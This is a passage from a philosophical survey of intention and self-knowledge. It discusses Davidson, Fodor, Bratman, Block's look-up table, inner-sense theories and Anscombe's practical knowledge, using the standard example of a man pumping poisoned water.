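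Smith accepts that others must be able to know what a person means, but argues that it does not follow that the meaning is located in observable behaviour. Gross examines a 2005 book on Davidson by Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, who could not find a persuasive argument that there is nothing more to the facts than the interpreter's evidence. The evidence for a thing need not be what the thing consists of, as with Speaks's electrons. Charity explains how an interpreter can get started, but a speaker might still have thoughts that the best interpretation misses.

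### Reasons as causes

So far, Davidson's position resembles Dennett's, but Davidson added a condition about causes. He held that whether someone intends to lock a door by turning a key depends partly on whether the person wants to lock it and believes that turning the key will lock it. It also depends on whether this desire and belief have caused, "in the right way", a desire to turn the key.

The man at the pump may have two reasons to pump. He wants his wages, and he hates the party chiefs and would be glad to see them dead. Either reason would make his pumping look sensible. But he may be pumping only for the wages, and then his hatred does not explain what he is doing. On Davidson's view, this is because only the desire for wages caused him to pump.

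The words "in the right way" exclude accidents. Suppose the thought of killing the chiefs excites the man so much that his hand slips and knocks open a valve, which lets the poison through. His desire and his belief about the poison have caused the result he wanted, but he did not open the valve intentionally. Davidson does not say in this passage what the right way is.

Davidson could treat reasons as causes because he thought that every mental event is also a physical event. But which thought an event is depends partly on its history. He compared this with sunburn, which is a condition of the skin, though an identical condition is not sunburn unless the sun caused it. For the same reason, he denied that an exact physical copy of him that lightning had just created by chance would have any thoughts at first.

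The causal condition makes it harder to say what an interpreter could find out about an intention. She could often discover which reason moved the man by seeing whether he kept pumping after his employer stopped paying him, or after the chiefs moved away. But if either reason would have been enough to keep him pumping, she could not learn from either test which one did. Davidson's claim about what there is to learn, in the form just given, covers meanings and beliefs, and does not guarantee that an interpreter could always identify the cause of an action.

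### The argument for the speaker's authority

In "First Person Authority" (1984), one of the essays in the collection, Davidson asked why we presume that people are right about their own attitudes. He thought Ryle was wrong to deny a difference in kind between a speaker's claims about his own attitudes and other people's claims about them. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein had accepted the difference, and observed that we ascribe beliefs to other people from their behaviour but to ourselves without evidence. Davidson agreed but did not think this explained anything, because claims without evidence are not usually more trustworthy than claims with it. The observation also raises a sceptical doubt about whether "believes" means the same thing when I apply it to you because of your behaviour and when I apply it to myself without evidence.

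His own argument concerns someone who says "Wagner died happy". We can set it out in five steps:

1. The speaker and the hearer both know that the speaker holds this sentence true.
2. Anyone who knows this, and also knows what the speaker meant by the sentence, knows what belief he expressed.
3. The hearer has to work out what the speaker meant from his other words, his actions, his background and the surroundings. However easy this feels, the hearer may be wrong.
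4. The speaker does not have to interpret his own words in this way, and he cannot be wrong in general about what they mean.
5. We must therefore presume that the speaker knows what he believes, but we need not presume that the hearer does.

Davidson gave the speaker no advantage in step 1, because he wanted to explain the speaker's authority without assuming it. The argument therefore depends on step 4. To support that step, he imagined two people who speak unrelated languages and have only each other to talk to. The best the speaker can do is apply distinct sounds consistently to things he thinks the hearer will notice. There is no community whose usage he could be getting wrong. His sounds can be interpreted only if they form a pattern, and if they do, his words generally mean what he intends them to mean. He may sometimes slip, but it makes no sense to suppose that he is usually wrong.

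Davidson also wrote that the speaker cannot improve on saying that his utterance of "Wagner died happy" is true if and only if Wagner died happy. Many commentators have taken this remark to be the core of the argument. *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* replies that someone who knows no Spanish can use the same formula for "Está lloviendo" and be right every time, without knowing that the sentence is about rain. Davidson's own example of Mrs Malaprop also counts against this reading. She says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" and means a nice arrangement of epithets. She knows what she means, but if she explained it by repeating her own words, anyone who took them in the ordinary sense would misunderstand her. The argument is stronger if it relies on the point that speakers must know what they mean before anyone can interpret them.

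Davidson agreed that other people's evidence can overturn this presumption, but he thought it more durable than our trust in an eyewitness. We may stop believing a witness altogether if he proves short-sighted or prejudiced, but a person keeps a special claim to be right about his own attitudes even after we have overruled him. Davidson held, however, that a person has no direct authority over his unconscious attitudes. He added that psychoanalysts often treat a patient's recovery of this authority as the only solid evidence that the attitude was there all along.

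### From belief to intention

Davidson focused his argument on belief because he thought that authority over other attitudes nearly always depends at least partly on a belief. He recognised that intention is more complicated. He wrote that a person's special authority applies directly to claims about the desire and belief behind an action, but "less directly" to the claim that the desire and belief caused the action.

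Suppose the man at the pump says, "I intend to earn my wages, and I do not intend to poison anyone." He holds this true and knows what it means, so by Davidson's argument we should presume he knows that he believes it. The onlooker can accept this and still say that the belief is false. In the original example, someone who understands "Wagner died happy" and holds it true thereby believes that Wagner died happy, but holding a sentence about his own intentions true does not mean that the man has those intentions.

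The problem remains even if the sentence does not contain the word "intend". The man may hold true "The household will die" and understand it perfectly, but knowing what it means does not tell him whether he is making a prediction or announcing a plan. A doctoral dissertation, *Triangulation, Interpretation, and First-Person Authority* (2002), defends Davidson's explanation as it applies to belief but concludes that it is incomplete because it does not explain our authority about which attitude we take towards a given thought.

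A partial repair would start from the sentences that a speaker prefers true. If the man and his hearer both know that he would prefer "The chiefs are dead" to be true, only the hearer has to work out what he means by it, so we can presume that the man knows what he wants. But this assumes he knows that he has the preference. And because a preference is not yet an intention, he would also have to know whether this desire moved him to pump. Davidson's argument therefore supports the man's authority over the content of his beliefs and desires much better than it supports his denial that he is pumping in order to kill.

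### Presuming that speakers know, and explaining how

Even for belief, the argument may establish less than Davidson wanted. Ludwig (1994), in *First-Person Knowledge and Authority*, accepts that we can interpret only speakers who mostly know what their words mean. But he argues that an interpreter's need to assume this knowledge does not explain why speakers have it. We have to assume that someone has a hand if we think he can make a fist, but that does not explain why he has a hand. Davidson can add that everyone who speaks a language is in principle interpretable, which implies that speakers do know what they mean. Ludwig replies that this reverses the explanation, since people are interpretable because they know what they mean.

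Ludwig also asks us to imagine that he has a twin brother. They grew up in the same home, went to the same schools and spend most of their time together, so each understands the other's words almost perfectly. If authority came only from knowing what one's own words mean, the brother should know Ludwig's thoughts nearly as well as Ludwig does. Yet the brother knows little about the many thoughts Ludwig never expresses. When Ludwig does express one, the brother still has to judge whether he is sincere, which Ludwig does not have to do.

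This objection concerns step 1. To isolate the question of meaning, Davidson assumed that the hearer knows what the speaker holds true. In ordinary life, the speaker knows this better than the hearer does. Davidson admitted this, but said that using it in the explanation would make his argument circular. His argument thus explains one part of our authority and leaves out another that may be larger.

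*Davidson on Self-Knowledge* defends Davidson by arguing that speakers could not always rely on interpreting themselves to learn what they mean. If they did, each interpretation would need another, and they would never mean anything definite that somebody else could interpret. This is a good reason to think speakers have some knowledge of what they mean that does not come from interpretation, but it does not explain how they have it.

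Smith thinks the missing element is the speaker's conscious experience. When we talk, we are immediately aware of what we are saying, but the radical interpreter builds her theory without evidence about this awareness. She might make good sense of a speaker's sounds and still assign them meanings that he would not. Smith proposes adding experience to Davidson's account of how words first acquire meaning, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. Ludwig also thinks consciousness must play a part, but he doubts that anyone can explain self-knowledge in more basic terms. He regards self-knowledge as part of what it is to be a rational agent.

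An onlooker can reasonably presume that the man at the pump is right about himself without knowing how he manages it, but she will find it harder to tell when he is likely to be wrong. McCullagh (2002), in *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, objects that on Davidson's account no ordinary speaker could lack self-knowledge, although we sometimes say, apparently correctly, that people do. Davidson did say that people make mistakes about their attitudes and deceive themselves, but his argument only helps to explain mistakes about what one's words mean. If a man sincerely denies that he wants the chiefs dead, although everything he does suggests otherwise, his mistake is unlikely to be about what "dead" means.

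### What is left for the speaker to know

Davidson and Dennett both allowed that there may be no fact that decides between two interpretations of a speaker. If there is none, it is hard to see what the speaker knows when he knows what he means.

Gross explains the problem with an example based on one of Davidson's. An interpreter expects a woman to call a certain object blue, but she holds true the sentence "It is green". The interpreter can translate "green" in the usual way and conclude that she is wrong about the object, or he can decide that she uses "green" for both green and bluish things and is right. If nothing else in the evidence favours either choice, then for Davidson there is no fact about which is correct.

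The woman might protest, "By 'green' I mean green, and not green or bluish." But the interpreter has to interpret this sentence too, and he can make it true on either scheme by translating "green" the same way throughout. She keeps her authority under both schemes, since on each she knows what she means and believes, so her authority does not help him choose between them.

Lepore and Ludwig object that a speaker knows her own mind without relying on behavioural evidence, so her point of view might show that one interpretation is right and the other wrong. In reply, Gross distinguishes two claims. One is that the interpreter's evidence is enough to settle every fact about what she means and believes. The other is that nobody can know these facts without using that evidence. Davidson needs only the first, so he can allow that she knows what she means without consulting her behaviour. Anyone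 who says that her knowledge might favour one interpretation is assuming that there is a further fact to know, which Davidson denied.

Davidson thought people find this hard to accept because they imagine a thought as an inner object that the mind inspects. On that picture, the woman could look inward and see which of two objects was there. Davidson wanted to replace this picture with his comparison to temperature scales. The interpreter uses sentences to keep track of her thoughts as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures, and she can know what she thinks without having those sentences in mind.

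Lepore and Ludwig have another objection, which Gross takes more seriously. Suppose that, according to one acceptable theory, "Alpha is a gavagai" is true if and only if Alpha is a rabbit, and that, according to another, it is true if and only if Alpha is a squirrel. If both theories are correct, then Alpha is a rabbit if and only if Alpha is a squirrel, which is false. Davidson answered that the theories describe different languages and that an utterance does not belong to just one language. Gross sees serious obstacles to developing this answer. But the objection does not depend on anything that only the speaker knows, so although indeterminacy may be incoherent in such cases, that is not because it conflicts with first-person authority.

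Some disputes about intention resemble the one about "green". The pumper who says he does not "intend" to poison the household may be using the word only for a person's main purpose. If so, an onlooker who uses it for everything a person knowingly brings about can accept his denial and still say, in her own sense, that he intends the poisoning. They describe the same state of mind but use "intend" differently. But if both use "intend" for what a person aims at, changing the translation will not reconcile them, and one of them is probably wrong.

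Gross suggests that some evidence about meaning might be unavailable both to the speaker and to Davidson's interpreter. When someone under stress says "I need a drink", "drink" may have a separate meaning that covers only alcohol, or it may have its general meaning while the context supplies the rest. Reaction times or recordings of the brain's electrical activity could in principle favour one answer even if neither the speaker nor an observer could tell which was right. Gross doubts that such measurements would settle the case of "green". But if they could settle even one question about meaning that ordinary observation leaves open, Davidson's fully informed interpreter would not have learned everything about what the speaker means.

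## Realism about intentions as inner states

Realists think an intention is a state in the agent's brain that helps to cause what the agent does. Behaviour is evidence of that state, as a fever is evidence of an infection. On this view, an interpreter like Davidson's, who may not examine the speaker's brain, could have all the behavioural evidence there is and still be wrong about the intention.

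Everyday descriptions of action seem to assume inner causes. Ned Block points out that motions that are throwing when they have one mental cause might be a dance to get ants off when they have another. A realist would likewise say that the intention of the man at the pump depends on which inner state is keeping his arm moving.

### Fodor's inner sentences

Jerry Fodor worked out this view in the most detail. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he separated the claim that internal mental states with causal powers exist from the further claim that such states are not physical. He accepted only the first claim.

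According to Fodor, to have a belief, a desire or an intention is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation, which is something like a sentence in an inner code. The sentence's meaning fixes what the state is about, and the relation makes it a belief or an intention. Philosophers often picture these relations as boxes, which stand for ways the brain uses a sentence and need not be places. If the pumper merely expects the household to die, a sentence meaning that they will die is in his belief box, and if he intends to kill them, it is also in his intention box. Fodor can thus explain simply how predicting a death differs from planning one, which Davidson's argument about the speaker's authority left unexplained.

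Fodor drew on computers to explain how the meaning of a sentence could move an arm. A machine that recognises only the shapes of symbols can take "if the pump runs, the cistern fills" and "the pump runs" and print "the cistern fills". Because of how its symbols are arranged, it does what someone who understood them would do. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015), which treats Fodor's book *Psychosemantics* as the best case yet made for the view, says that attitudes act through "their semantically sensitive syntax".

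In that book, published in 1987, Fodor argued that our success in predicting one another is evidence that such states are real. In his example, a stranger telephones from Arizona and asks him to give a lecture there next week. He accepts and names his flight, and days later the two men meet at the airport. Fodor thought the best explanation of such successes was that the states we ascribe to people exist and cause the behavior we predict. But Dennett told a very similar story about Mrs Gardner and the bottle of wine and concluded only that there is a real pattern in what people do, so successful prediction doesn't show which of them is right.

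Another of Fodor's arguments gives stronger support for inner sentences. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if thoughts were built from reusable parts, as sentences are. People who take the intentional stance assume that thoughts are related in this way, but the stance doesn't explain why.

Dennett doubted that the explanation would be a store of sentences. In *Get Real* (1994), he pointed to CYC, a computer system with millions of hand-coded propositions and an engine for drawing inferences from them. He said most cognitive scientists thought it a brave attempt at an impossible project. Its failure is weak evidence about brains, which acquire their contents by learning rather than hand-coding, but it does show that having the right sentences inside is not obviously enough.

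Dennett also imagined two robots that act just like a woman called Mary. One, Ruth, has internal processes that closely match Mary's, while the other, Sally, computes the same results by a different method. As Stich reports, Dennett held that we can ascribe all of Mary's beliefs and desires to both robots, because the ascriptions predict what they do equally well. A realist has to ask whether anything in Sally plays the role of Mary's intentions, and so needs to know what that role is.

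### The work an intention does

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman explained why people need the commitment that he thought separates intending from wanting. They have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own future selves, so they cannot decide everything at the last moment. An intention settles a question in advance. Once the pumper intends to kill the party chiefs on Friday, he stops weighing whether to do it unless something important changes. He can plan how to keep the servants from testing the water, and he will not agree to spend Friday in another town.

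Bratman used these features to separate what a person intends from what he merely expects. He compared two bombers who attack a munitions factory next to a school. Both know the children will die, but only one wants their deaths, as a way of demoralising the enemy. That bomber has to work out how to make sure the children die. If he considers moving some troops and realises this would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school, he has a reason not to move them that the other bomber lacks.

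Someone who takes the intentional stance could accept all of this as a better description of the pattern. The realist adds that a single state causes all these effects and persists while the man sleeps and shows none of them. The effects tend to stop together, which supports the realist's claim. If the poisoner learns that the chiefs have left for good, he stops worrying about the servants and can make other plans for Friday. A common cause would explain this, although Bratman's account doesn't require the cause to be a sentence.

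### Block's look-up table

If the intentional stance captures all there is to having intentions, two systems that would behave alike in every possible circumstance cannot differ in what they intend. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that Block thought refuted claims of this kind. His immediate target was a definition of intelligence inspired by Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The definition counts a system as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything someone might say to it. By "intelligent" Block meant something like having thought or reason at all.

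The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagined programmers listing all those in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and replies with that conversation's second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is over. The machine has a sensible reply to whatever the judge says, yet Block thought that it had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any cleverness in its replies belonged to the programmers.

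He compared it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but once we learn his method we stop taking them as evidence of his skill.

Suppose the machine types "I'm going to see my sister on Sunday". Its later remarks will fit this plan because the programmers chose them to fit. But the machine only searches for its next line. It never works out how to get to the sister's house or turns down another invitation because of the visit. If intentions have the functions Bratman described, the machine has no intentions.

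Block accepted that a thinking thing need not be built like us. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent because their brains processed information differently. His argument rules out at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour as sufficient for intelligence, but gives little guidance on which ways are sufficient. It therefore supports realism in general, but not Fodor's theory of inner sentences.

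### Could anyone build it?

As far as anyone knows, nobody could build a lookup table that passes the Turing test. Block calculated that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The table would also have to store delays. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that Aunt Bertha, the person being imitated, would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a program that answered both at the same speed would be recognizable as a machine.

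Critics have used this to defend behavioural tests. Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) concludes that no machine that works by memorising could pass Turing's test. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing needed to claim only that anything that passes the test in the actual world thinks. Dennett also held that "in our world" only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass.

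This reply deals with a practical worry. An onlooker who talks for an hour with something that always answers sensibly can be confident that it is not consulting Block's table. But Block was asking what thinking is, so he needed only a machine that is logically possible. The reply may even concede his point, because if we can trust good conversation only because thinking alone could produce it, then conversation is evidence of thinking rather than thinking itself. Block similarly answered that amending the definition to require sensible replies without an impossibly long search places a condition on what happens inside the machine.

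Dennett's account of real patterns does not exclude the machine either. "It says what Aunt Bertha would say" describes the machine's replies far more briefly than the table does, so the pattern is real by the standard he applied to the black bars. He can accept that the machine has Aunt Bertha's intentions, or he can follow Bennett's advice and add a requirement about how the behaviour is produced.

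In *Get Real*, Dennett instead challenged Block's verdict. A navigator who looks up his position in a book of tables shows foresight, because somebody did the hard calculations ahead of time. If we learned that Oscar Wilde lay awake composing his witticisms and memorised them for later, they would still be his. Dennett thinks a table of clever replies would also be the work of an intelligent agent, though it might be unclear which one. He seems right about the cleverness, but that doesn't give the table any intentions. Wilde's prepared jokes express his intentions at dinner because he is there and chooses to tell them.

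McDermott's version is harder for Block to answer because the machine's apparent intelligence cannot be credited to programmers. In it, scientists build a computer model of a mind, and automatic rules for speeding up programs then convert the model, step by step, into a table. McDermott argues that if we ascribe mental states to the model, we should ascribe them to the table too, since it is only an optimised version of the same program. However, the conversion removes the steps in which the model weighed options and worked out means, so a realist who accepts Bratman's account has reason to say that it removes the intentions too. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's conclusion on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour disqualifies it, not its inner process.

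### Might there be no such states?

If intentions are inner causes, then science could discover that nobody has any. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that it probably will. He regarded our everyday talk of beliefs, desires and intentions as a poor theory of what causes behaviour. He said it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, learning or mental illness, has barely changed since the ancient Greeks, and does not fit the findings of neuroscience. Chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release, when a better theory explained burning without it. Churchland expected beliefs and intentions to be abandoned in the same way. The onlooker and the man at the pump would then both be wrong, because the man would have no intention for them to disagree about.

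Dennett designed the intentional stance partly to avoid this danger. As Stich explains, Dennett saw no reason to think that you and I run the same program. He feared that if a belief had to be a particular state of a program, psychologists might show that people have no beliefs, and he thought that without beliefs there could be no moral responsibility. Someone who ascribes a belief from the intentional stance makes no claim about the program, so such a discovery would not refute the ascription.

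Fodor replied to the sceptics that everyday psychology works, and that nothing else predicts what people will do nearly as well. He also thought that losing it would be the worst intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* goes further and suggests that without such attitudes we would not even be baffled by one another. But the harm of giving up a belief is not evidence that the belief is true.

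A better answer is that Churchland's complaints mostly concern matters that everyday psychology barely addresses. Our ignorance about why people sleep casts little doubt on the claim that people make plans and keep them. To show that there are no intentions, neuroscientists would have to find that nothing in the brain lasts from the decision to the act and guides what happens in between. That would be surprising, given how often people do what they said they would. They might instead find that many scattered processes fill this role together. The realist could then call the whole arrangement the intention, but this would bring the view close to Dennett's mild realism.

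Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, rejects Fodor and Churchland's shared assumption that we use a rough scientific theory about inner causes when we explain people's actions in everyday life. If Gall is right, neuroscience can neither confirm nor refute what we ordinarily say about intentions.

### A monitor inside the mind

On the realist view, having an intention is different from knowing that one has it, so something must carry information from the intention of the man at the pump to what he says about it. Inner-sense theories propose a mechanism for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-knowledge traces the idea to John Locke and describes its modern form, in which a monitor takes mental states as input and produces representations of them. David Armstrong called this a "self-scanning process". In the version Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend, the monitor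 reuses the content of the state it detects. When the man intends to fill the cistern, it copies "fill the cistern" into a new belief, "I intend to fill the cistern".

This explains how he can say what he is doing without looking at his arm. He does not infer his intention from evidence, and he need not know that he has a monitor. His belief counts as knowledge because the mechanism that produces it is reliable. But the link between the intention and the belief is an ordinary causal one, so it can fail. The monitor might not detect an intention, or it might produce a belief in an intention he does not have.

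The weight of a sincere denial then depends on how often the monitor fails and on the other evidence. Suppose that it never invents an intention but misses one real intention in ten. If the man's conduct has led an onlooker to think it 50 per cent likely that he intends the poisoning, his denial should lower the probability to about 9 per cent. If his conduct had already made the charge 95 per cent likely, the same denial should lower it only to about 66 per cent, or to about 90 per cent if guilt makes him miss half of such intentions. Nobody knows the real rates. Alvin Goldman calls the difficulty of finding out how far to trust introspection "the problem of calibration". With intentions, we can at least check what people say against what they go on to do, but a mismatch may only mean that they changed their minds.

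On this view, the agent has a privileged position only because of how the brain happens to be wired. Armstrong accepted that a monitor could in principle connect one person directly to another's mental states. A scientist who could read an agent's intention from the brain might therefore deserve more trust than the agent. A similar hope of reading intentions directly motivates searches for intention-like representations inside language models.

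Paul Boghossian raised a difficulty that applies especially to Bratman's account. If a state is an intention partly because it will resist reconsideration and rule out other plans, it is hard to see how inspecting it now could show that it is an intention. Some philosophers reply that we can recognise a thing without checking all the features that make it what it is. A defender of the monitor can add that it can label its input correctly without inspecting it, if that input comes only from the system that stores intentions.

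Sydney Shoemaker objected to the idea that we detect our own states by something like perception. If we did, a person could lose this ability and keep all his others, as a blind person loses only his sight. Such a "self-blind" person would be fully rational and would understand what beliefs and intentions are, but could learn about his own only by watching himself. Shoemaker thought that nobody could be like this. A rational man who believed that it was raining would see that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it", and that he should say yes if asked whether he believed it was raining. He would come to speak and act just like someone who knows his own mind, and Shoemaker saw no reason to deny that he knew it.

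A realist persuaded by Block should distrust this last step, because it infers that a person knows something from the fact that he behaves like someone who knows it. Amy Kind instead grants Shoemaker his conclusion, but replies that even if every rational creature can know its own mind, it might do so through an inner sense. On this view, a working monitor may be part of what it takes to be rational, and someone who lost it altogether would lose some of his rationality too.

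Even if Shoemaker is right, his argument shows only that the man at the pump cannot be blind to his mind as a whole. A rational man who usually knows what he intends could still be unaware of a particular intention, especially one he would be ashamed to find.

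## Anscombe and her successors on the agent's own knowledge

Inner-sense theorists hold that the man at the pump knows what he intends because a monitor detects a state that was already there. According to Anscombe, his knowledge of what he is intentionally doing helps make it the action it is, and he does not get that knowledge by detecting something, even by looking inward.

### Refusing the question "Why?"

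The pumper can refuse Anscombe's question "Why?" by saying he did not know he was tapping out a rhythm. He can also refuse it if he knows only because he has just noticed. In *Knowledge Aided by Observation*, Haddock adapts one of Anscombe's examples to show this. Someone hears a bell, sees that a person is ringing it, and then realises that he is that person, perhaps because his elbow is on the button. He now knows he is ringing the bell, but he learned it the way he might have learned it about a stranger. He can explain how it came about, but he has no reason for doing it.

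Speaks gives the example of a patient in physical therapy who sees in a mirror that a machine is moving her arm in circles. She knows her arm is moving, but it would make no sense to ask what she is moving it for. Speaks concludes that an agent who acts intentionally must know what he is doing without observing it, a stronger condition than the one Anscombe first stated.

Anscombe's model for an agent's knowledge of its own intentional actions is the way people know the position of their limbs. A man can usually say that his knee is bent without relying on a tingle or any other separate sensation. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, traces the idea to late notes by Anscombe's mentor Wittgenstein, who let his finger swing slightly, felt almost nothing in it, and could still describe exactly how it moved. Anscombe called this knowledge because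 the man can be wrong about his knee. She did not count the ability to say where one feels a pain as knowledge, since there is no difference between knowing where one feels it and only thinking that one knows. So when she extended the idea to intentional actions, she was not claiming that agents are infallible about what they do.

People also know some involuntary movements in this way, such as the jerk of a leg on the edge of sleep. Anscombe therefore had to say which answers to "Why?" give a reason for acting. Such an answer may mention something the agent hopes to bring about, or it may interpret the action, as "out of friendship" does. It may also mention something in the past, if it involves an idea of good or harm, as in revenge. An answer that gives only evidence or a mere cause does not give a reason for acting.

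Speaks tests a simpler version of this account, on which a person acts intentionally if he knows without observation both what he is doing and what is causing it. He objects that a man who falls over because he is dizzy may know both. Anscombe's full account escapes this objection, because dizziness gives the man no reason for falling. Speaks also objects that people sometimes deceive themselves about why they are acting, even when they act intentionally. Anscombe could accept this, since she held that someone who answers "I don't know why I did it" has not rejected the question "Why?". But then a person can act intentionally without reliably knowing his own reasons.

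### The shopper and the detective

A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If nothing goes wrong, the two lists will match. But suppose the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he comes home with margarine. He has made a mistake in his shopping, and he cannot correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his record, and he should change the word.

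The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. The detective has to make his list fit the basket, and the shopper has to make the basket fit his list. Anscombe thought that modern philosophers had modelled all knowledge on the detective's list, and so could not make sense of an agent who knows what he is doing without checking. She called such an agent's knowledge practical knowledge.

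The comparison explains why a mismatch does not always count against what the agent had in mind. It does not yet show that he knows anything, because a shopping list resembles an order, and an order that nobody obeys is not knowledge. Anscombe raised this problem herself, using the example of a man who directs a building project that he never sees. He knows what the builders are doing if they carry out his orders, but it is hard to see what he knows if they ignore him. Many readers have concluded that practical knowledge must be partly independent of what happens, which also makes it easier to believe that the agent can have it without looking. Ozaltun thinks that they have misread Anscombe, and that by practical knowledge she meant knowledge of what happens.

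The stronger reading fits her claim, borrowed from Aquinas, that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Schwenkler, in *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'*, illustrates the claim with a woman, Vashti, who is moving her hand, cracking an egg, making a soufflé and preparing her daughter's breakfast. On Anscombe's view, Vashti's understanding of what she is doing makes the cracking a means to the soufflé, and nothing in the movements of her hand and the egg does so. "Cause" here has the old sense of what makes something the kind of thing it is, not an earlier event that sets her hand moving.

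Speaks thinks this reverses the explanation. If someone asked how he knows he is walking to the refrigerator, he would say he knows because he is doing it intentionally. A defender of Anscombe could reply that his knowledge and his intention are not separate, so neither has to explain the other. That reply is easiest to accept when the agent is right about what he is doing, and much harder to apply when he is confused about his aims.

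Hanna Pickard has proposed a less mysterious explanation, that agents know what they are doing because they feel their bodies move. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, replies that this feedback takes about 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, whereas a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before she starts. A bigger difficulty than the delay is how little agents could learn from the feeling. The pumper might learn from a sensation in his arm that it is going up and down, but he could not learn from it that he is filling a cistern or earning his wages.

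Anscombe also held that it is "necessarily the rare exception" for a man to be wrong about what he is doing, at least under its more immediate descriptions. Newstead compares this with Davidson's argument that speakers cannot be wrong about most things. If what people did rarely matched their own accounts of it, nobody could pick out the descriptions under which they acted intentionally. This is a good reason to believe the man when he says he is pumping. It gives much less support to what he says about his further aims, because he might be right about every immediate description and still be mistaken about why he is pumping.

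### "I was only doing my job"

Anscombe denied that an agent is the sole authority on his intentions, but she could explain why people suppose that he is. They often want to know his further aim, which may not show in what he does. They ask about his intention only when it isn't obvious, and his answer often settles the matter. He can also form an intention and abandon it before acting. In all these cases other people have little evidence of his intention, and such cases are not representative of intentions in general.

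The pumper who has heard about the poison might say, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job." This gives a reason for pumping but not for poisoning anyone. If it is true, then by Anscombe's test he pumps intentionally but does not intentionally poison the household. This seems to let any hired killer avoid killing intentionally just by telling himself, as he starts to pump, that he means to earn his pay.

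Anscombe thought it absurd that a man could determine his intentions by making such a speech to himself. What he says has to be true, and other people can check it up to a point. Pumping must really be his job, and he must be doing only what the job requires. If he comes in on his day off, or pumps longer than usual because the chiefs are entertaining guests, his wages do not explain what he does.

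But the checks may not settle it. An indifferent man and a man who is secretly pleased might work the same shift at the same speed, and perhaps only the pumper can say which he is. His saying it does not make it true, since he could be lying. Anscombe's account is weakest here, because it is hard to see what does make it true. She denied that "intentional" names an extra feature of the action, and she doubted that an interior act of intention decides what someone is really doing. A realist can say that the two men are in different inner states. Anscombe could answer that they would behave differently in other circumstances, for instance if someone offered the same wages for pumping clean water, but that brings her closer to Dennett than her remarks about the agent's knowledge suggest.

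### Ten carbon copies

Davidson imagined a man writing on a stack of paper with carbon paper between the sheets, pressing hard to make ten legible copies at once. He cannot tell whether the marks are reaching the last sheet. If they are, he is intentionally making ten copies without knowing that he is making ten. Schwenkler calls this perhaps the most influential criticism of the claim that people always know without observation what they are intentionally doing.

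Haddock thinks Davidson's example shows only that the man does not know he is making the copies at that very moment. Actions take time, and a person can know what he is in the middle of doing without knowing how much of it he has done. Someone rolling a boulder down a hill loses sight of it when it goes over the brow, but he still knows what he is doing and that he has pushed it that far.

This reply works only if the man is in the middle of making ten copies. If his pen has never marked the tenth sheet, it seems more accurate to say that he is making nine. Michael Thompson, who defends Anscombe's claim without qualification, points out that people in this position usually check and try again. A failed attempt can then be a stage in making ten copies, and the man can know that he is making them. If he has only one attempt, Thompson thinks his success is more like winning a bet. But this does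 not fit a skilled clerk who usually gets all ten copies. His success is hardly luck, and he still has to look before he knows.

Kieran Setiya proposes a weaker principle, that whenever someone acts intentionally, he does at least one thing in the belief that he is doing it. The clerk, for instance, correctly believes that he is writing and pressing hard. Anscombe wanted to use the agent's knowledge to tell which descriptions of an action are the intentional ones. Speaks accepts Setiya's principle but points out that it is too weak for this purpose. A man who switches on a light and thereby alerts a burglar does something in the belief that he is doing it, but he does not alert the burglar intentionally.

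Schwenkler accepts that a person can do something intentionally without knowing it, and may have to look to find out what he is doing. Aquinas held that God's knowledge could create things from nothing, but human beings have to work with materials that may not behave as they intend. On Schwenkler's view, the clerk's knowledge is practical because he uses it to guide his hand, pressing harder if he sees that the marks are getting faint. This view gives up Anscombe's most striking claim but keeps her contrast between the shopper and the detective, since the shopper may also look into his basket to see what he still has to buy.

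Failed actions raise the same problem. If the pipe has a hole, the pumper who says "I am filling the cistern" is wrong about what is happening. Anscombe considered whether the real contradiction of his statement is "Oh no, you aren't", said by someone who sets off to break the pipe with a pickaxe. This would treat the statement like an order, which people can obstruct but cannot show to be false. She decided that it did not solve the problem. Newstead says that a teacher who failed to write what she planned did not know what she was writing, but was not mistaken about what she was going to write.

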